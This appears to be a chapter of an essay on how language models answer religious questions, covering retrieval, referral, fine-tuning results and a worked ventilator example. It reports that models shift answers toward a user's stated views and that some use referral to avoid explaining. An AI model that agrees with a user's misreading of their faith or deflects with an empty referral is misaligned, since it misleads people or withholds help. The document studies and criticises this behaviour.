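Every religious group reported omissions more often than the non-religious participants, but the differences were not statistically significant. Combining the four religious groups gives a gap of about 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8. The people for whom religion mattered most reported omissions at the rate closest to that of the non-religious participants, which would be surprising if the lists mainly lacked religious reasons. The sample had only three Hindus and two Muslims.

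The format may have hidden some omissions. "Duty to protect life" could stand for a Catholic argument, a Jewish one or a secular one, so a participant might reasonably report that nothing was missing. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that some perspectives don't fit into values, rights and duties. The model is now mainly of historical interest, but a side-by-side answer has the same fault if it gives three religions a line each and reduces them all to "compassion". Zhang and colleagues' experiments with diverse answers suggest that it also helps to name the traditions, since a general request for variety may produce several secular answers.

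### Asking, looking up and referring

When a user hasn't said what she wants, a model can ask, "Would you like the practical side, what your religion teaches, or both?" This is worth asking only if the answer would change the advice. Chao's results for adding a tradition suggest that it would for a minority of questions. The user also has to know which label to give. A man raised in a Moroccan family may follow Maliki practice without ever having heard the word, so "Where did your family learn to pray?" might work better than a list of schools. A person in immediate danger should get help without having to answer such questions first.

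Developers can also connect a model to a library of religious texts. A program searches the library for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers from those passages and cites them. This can supply exact wording that models tend to lack, such as the conditions of a *salam* contract, but the accuracy of the answer then depends partly on which texts someone chose for the library. Exodus prescribes an eye for an eye, but the rabbis of the Talmud read the verse as requiring payment for the injury, so a library with the Torah and no Talmud would mislead a user about Jewish law. An old edition of the Catholic Catechism would mislead a user about the Church's teaching on the death penalty, because Pope Francis changed that passage in 2018 to call the penalty inadmissible.

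A fair test would give a model the same questions with no texts, with the right school's texts, and with another school's texts that contradict the right school's. If a model asked about the Maliki school was given Hanafi texts and attributed their rulings to the Maliki school, it would be repeating what it had just read regardless of which school the rulings came from.

Sometimes the best answer is to refer the user to a scholar. In Jewish and Islamic law, a ruling for one person can depend on facts that a general account leaves out, such as how ill she is or what alternatives she can afford. But a model can also use referral to avoid explaining anything, and FiqhQA's results show that refusals may depend more on the prompt's wording than on the model's knowledge. In a useful referral, the model explains the argument as far as it can, identifies the fact or dispute that remains open, and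 says what kind of scholar could settle it. A model that only says "consult a religious leader" does none of this, and may send a Shafi'i user to a Hanafi imam.

### Tuning a model on a group's answers

If prompts aren't enough, a developer can train the model on what a religious group says. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried this with survey answers in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave three models 63 short profiles, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, and asked how important God was in each person's life on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared the models' answers with those of matching people in the World Values Survey from the United States, Slovakia and China.

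Before any extra training, Google's Gemma answered 7 for almost every profile. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, usually answered 7 or 8 even for Chinese profiles, although 52% of the Chinese respondents chose 1. Qwen therefore overstated the importance of religion, the opposite of a secular default. The researchers suspect that raters had considered moderately religious answers safer, but they did not test the raters or a base model.

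They then trained the Polish model Bielik on the answers of the five groups it had matched worst, all American. They left out every question about religion, so any improvement on the question about God had to come from other topics. The model's answers to that question improved for all five groups, by an average of 16.8%. For the American men in the example, the average distance between the model's answers and the real ones fell from 3.3 points to 2.6 on the ten-point scale.

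The same training also made Bielik describe Chinese people as more religious. Its answers got worse for 20 of 23 Chinese profiles, and afterwards the five worst-matched groups were all Chinese. The reported average deterioration of 50% sounds worse than it was, because Bielik had previously matched these groups well. On average, its answers for them ended up about as inaccurate as its answers for Slovaks had been before training. Qwen was trained on five Chinese groups and got worse for four of them.

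Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that Qwen failed because it is the smaller model, but the two models also had different targets and starting errors, so size is only one possible reason. The clearer lesson is that developers should check the groups they weren't trying to help. Neither model's average over all the other profiles changed significantly, because improvements for one country offset losses for another.

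This kind of training is also poorly suited to producing faithful accounts. Each example taught the model only a group's most common answer, which encourages it to treat the group as uniform. A model can also learn that a man would rate God's importance at 10 without learning why. A developer who wanted faithful explanations would do better to train on arguments written by scholars from several schools, then test the model on religions left out of the training.

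### A question about a ventilator

The following prompt and answer are an invented example that combines several of these methods. The user names the traditions, asks for sources and reasons first, and tells the model not to judge which religion is right.

> My father is 84 and dying of lung disease. He is unconscious and on a ventilator, and his doctors say he will not recover. He is an Orthodox Jew and my mother is Catholic. What would each religion say about turning the ventilator off? For each one, give me the authorities and the argument before the conclusion. Tell me where its own experts disagree, but please don't tell me which religion is right.

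A good answer could fit into four paragraphs:

> Catholic teaching holds that people must take reasonable care of life but need not use every means to prolong it. Pope Pius XII applied this to ventilators in 1957. Under the Vatican's 1980 Declaration on Euthanasia, a patient close to death may refuse treatment that would only prolong life briefly and painfully. The argument depends on the burden of the treatment and on what the family intends. Stopping a treatment that no longer helps your father would mean accepting a death nobody can prevent, but stopping it in order to kill him would be euthanasia. On this view, you could turn the ventilator off and keep him comfortable. Catholics disagree more about feeding tubes, which John Paul II described in 2004 as ordinary care in principle. Jewish law forbids any act that shortens a life, even one with only hours left. But Moses Isserles, a sixteenth-century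 authority, allowed people to remove something that merely holds back death, such as the noise of someone chopping wood outside. Orthodox rabbis disagree about whether a ventilator is like that noise. Many say that it keeps the patient breathing, so switching it off would shorten his life. Rabbi Haim David Halevy thought it only held back death, and allowed doctors to disconnect it. Rabbi Eliezer Waldenberg proposed putting ventilators on timers, so that doctors could decide not to restart one that had stopped. An Israeli law of 2005 allows this in some cases. Many Orthodox rabbis would therefore tell you not to switch the machine off, but might let the doctors hold back new treatments. Catholic teaching also says families should respect a patient's reasonable wishes. If your father would want to follow Jewish law, it would help to call his rabbi today and to ask the doctors which decisions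 can wait until you have spoken.

A reader can check the answer against its sources. The Catholic argument is in Pius XII's November 1957 address to anaesthetists, part IV of the 1980 declaration, and paragraph 2278 of the Catechism. John Paul II's remark is from a March 2004 speech. Isserles's ruling is in his gloss on the *Shulhan Arukh*, the standard code of Jewish law (Yoreh De'ah 339:1). Halevy made his argument in the journal *Techumin* in 1981, and Waldenberg's proposal is in his collected rulings, the *Tzitz Eliezer* (13:89).

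The answer simplifies the Jewish debate. Isserles was writing about a *goses*, a person very close to death, and rabbis also argue about whether a patient on a ventilator counts as one. A rabbi would need to know this before ruling, which is one reason for the referral.

A poorer answer might say that the Church allows the family to stop treatment because the father's quality of life is so low. The conclusion would be the same, but informed Catholics would reject the reason, since their argument weighs the burden of the treatment, not the worth of the patient's life. If the user then asked about a disabled man living contentedly on a ventilator at home, the quality-of-life reason might count against keeping him alive, while the Catholic one would give no ground for stopping a treatment he doesn't find burdensome.

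### When the user's faith changes the answer too much

If the user had written, "I'm Catholic, so I know we have to keep him alive at any cost," a model should tell him that his Church doesn't teach this. It may agree with him instead, because models tend to adjust their answers to the user's views. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on political topics. Every model with enough data moved towards liberal positions when a biography called the user a liberal, and towards conservative positions when it called the user a conservative. A stated ideology shifted the answers far more than the user's race, gender, age or education did.

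The study concerns politics, and a stated religion might have a weaker effect. Religion also differs from politics in that a model can make good use of it, for example by telling a Catholic more about Catholic teaching. But the model shouldn't treat his religion as a reason to tell him that the teaching is true, or that it says whatever he believes it says. To distinguish these uses, researchers could have a Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist each ask what the Catholic Church teaches about ventilators. The model might choose different examples for each, but the teaching and the reasons it gives should stay the same.

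Wording needs the same check. *Framing the Narrative* also found that changing only a contested term reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Some families think "Can we let him die?" and "Can we kill him by stopping the machine?" describe the same act, and others disagree. A faithful answer should explain that disagreement, because much of the religious argument is about which description is correct.

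Instructions may help a model give a faithful account of a teaching without endorsing it. When Chao rephrased his questions, added false premises and had users push back, scores changed less with the guided default (average stability 98.0) than with no guidance (92.9). Stability measures whether the quality of the answers held up, so a model could still change its account of a teaching without losing points.

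### Teachings that could put someone in danger

In one of Chao's examples, a user feels unsafe at home, but their spouse says their church's teaching on submission means staying. The user asks what the Bible says. A balanced account of how Christians read Paul's letter to the Ephesians would answer the question but could leave the user in danger. The model should first ask about immediate safety and explain how to reach emergency services or a domestic violence helpline. In the benchmark's pastoral scenarios, comparing perspectives scored 3.8 points lower than the guided default, which fits the worry that a survey of opinions can replace help.

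Faithfulness and safety conflict less often than they seem to, because many traditions limit their own rules. The U.S. Catholic bishops have written that nobody is expected to stay in an abusive marriage, and Jewish law sets aside nearly every commandment to save a life. An account that gives only the rule is both inaccurate and dangerous. A user who would ignore secular advice to leave an abusive marriage may also find the tradition's own exception more persuasive. A helpline or a doctor is a safer first referral than the user's pastor, who may be the person who told them to stay.

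Some teachings, such as the Jehovah's Witnesses' refusal of blood transfusions, have no such exception. If a mother asks how to explain the refusal to the hospital treating her bleeding son, a model can accurately describe the belief and the biblical commands to abstain from blood that Witnesses cite for it. But it should also tell her that he could die without a transfusion, that the doctors need to know about the bleeding now, and that courts in many countries allow doctors to transfuse a child against the parents' wishes. The model then takes a position on whether the boy needs urgent treatment but leaves her to interpret the biblical text.
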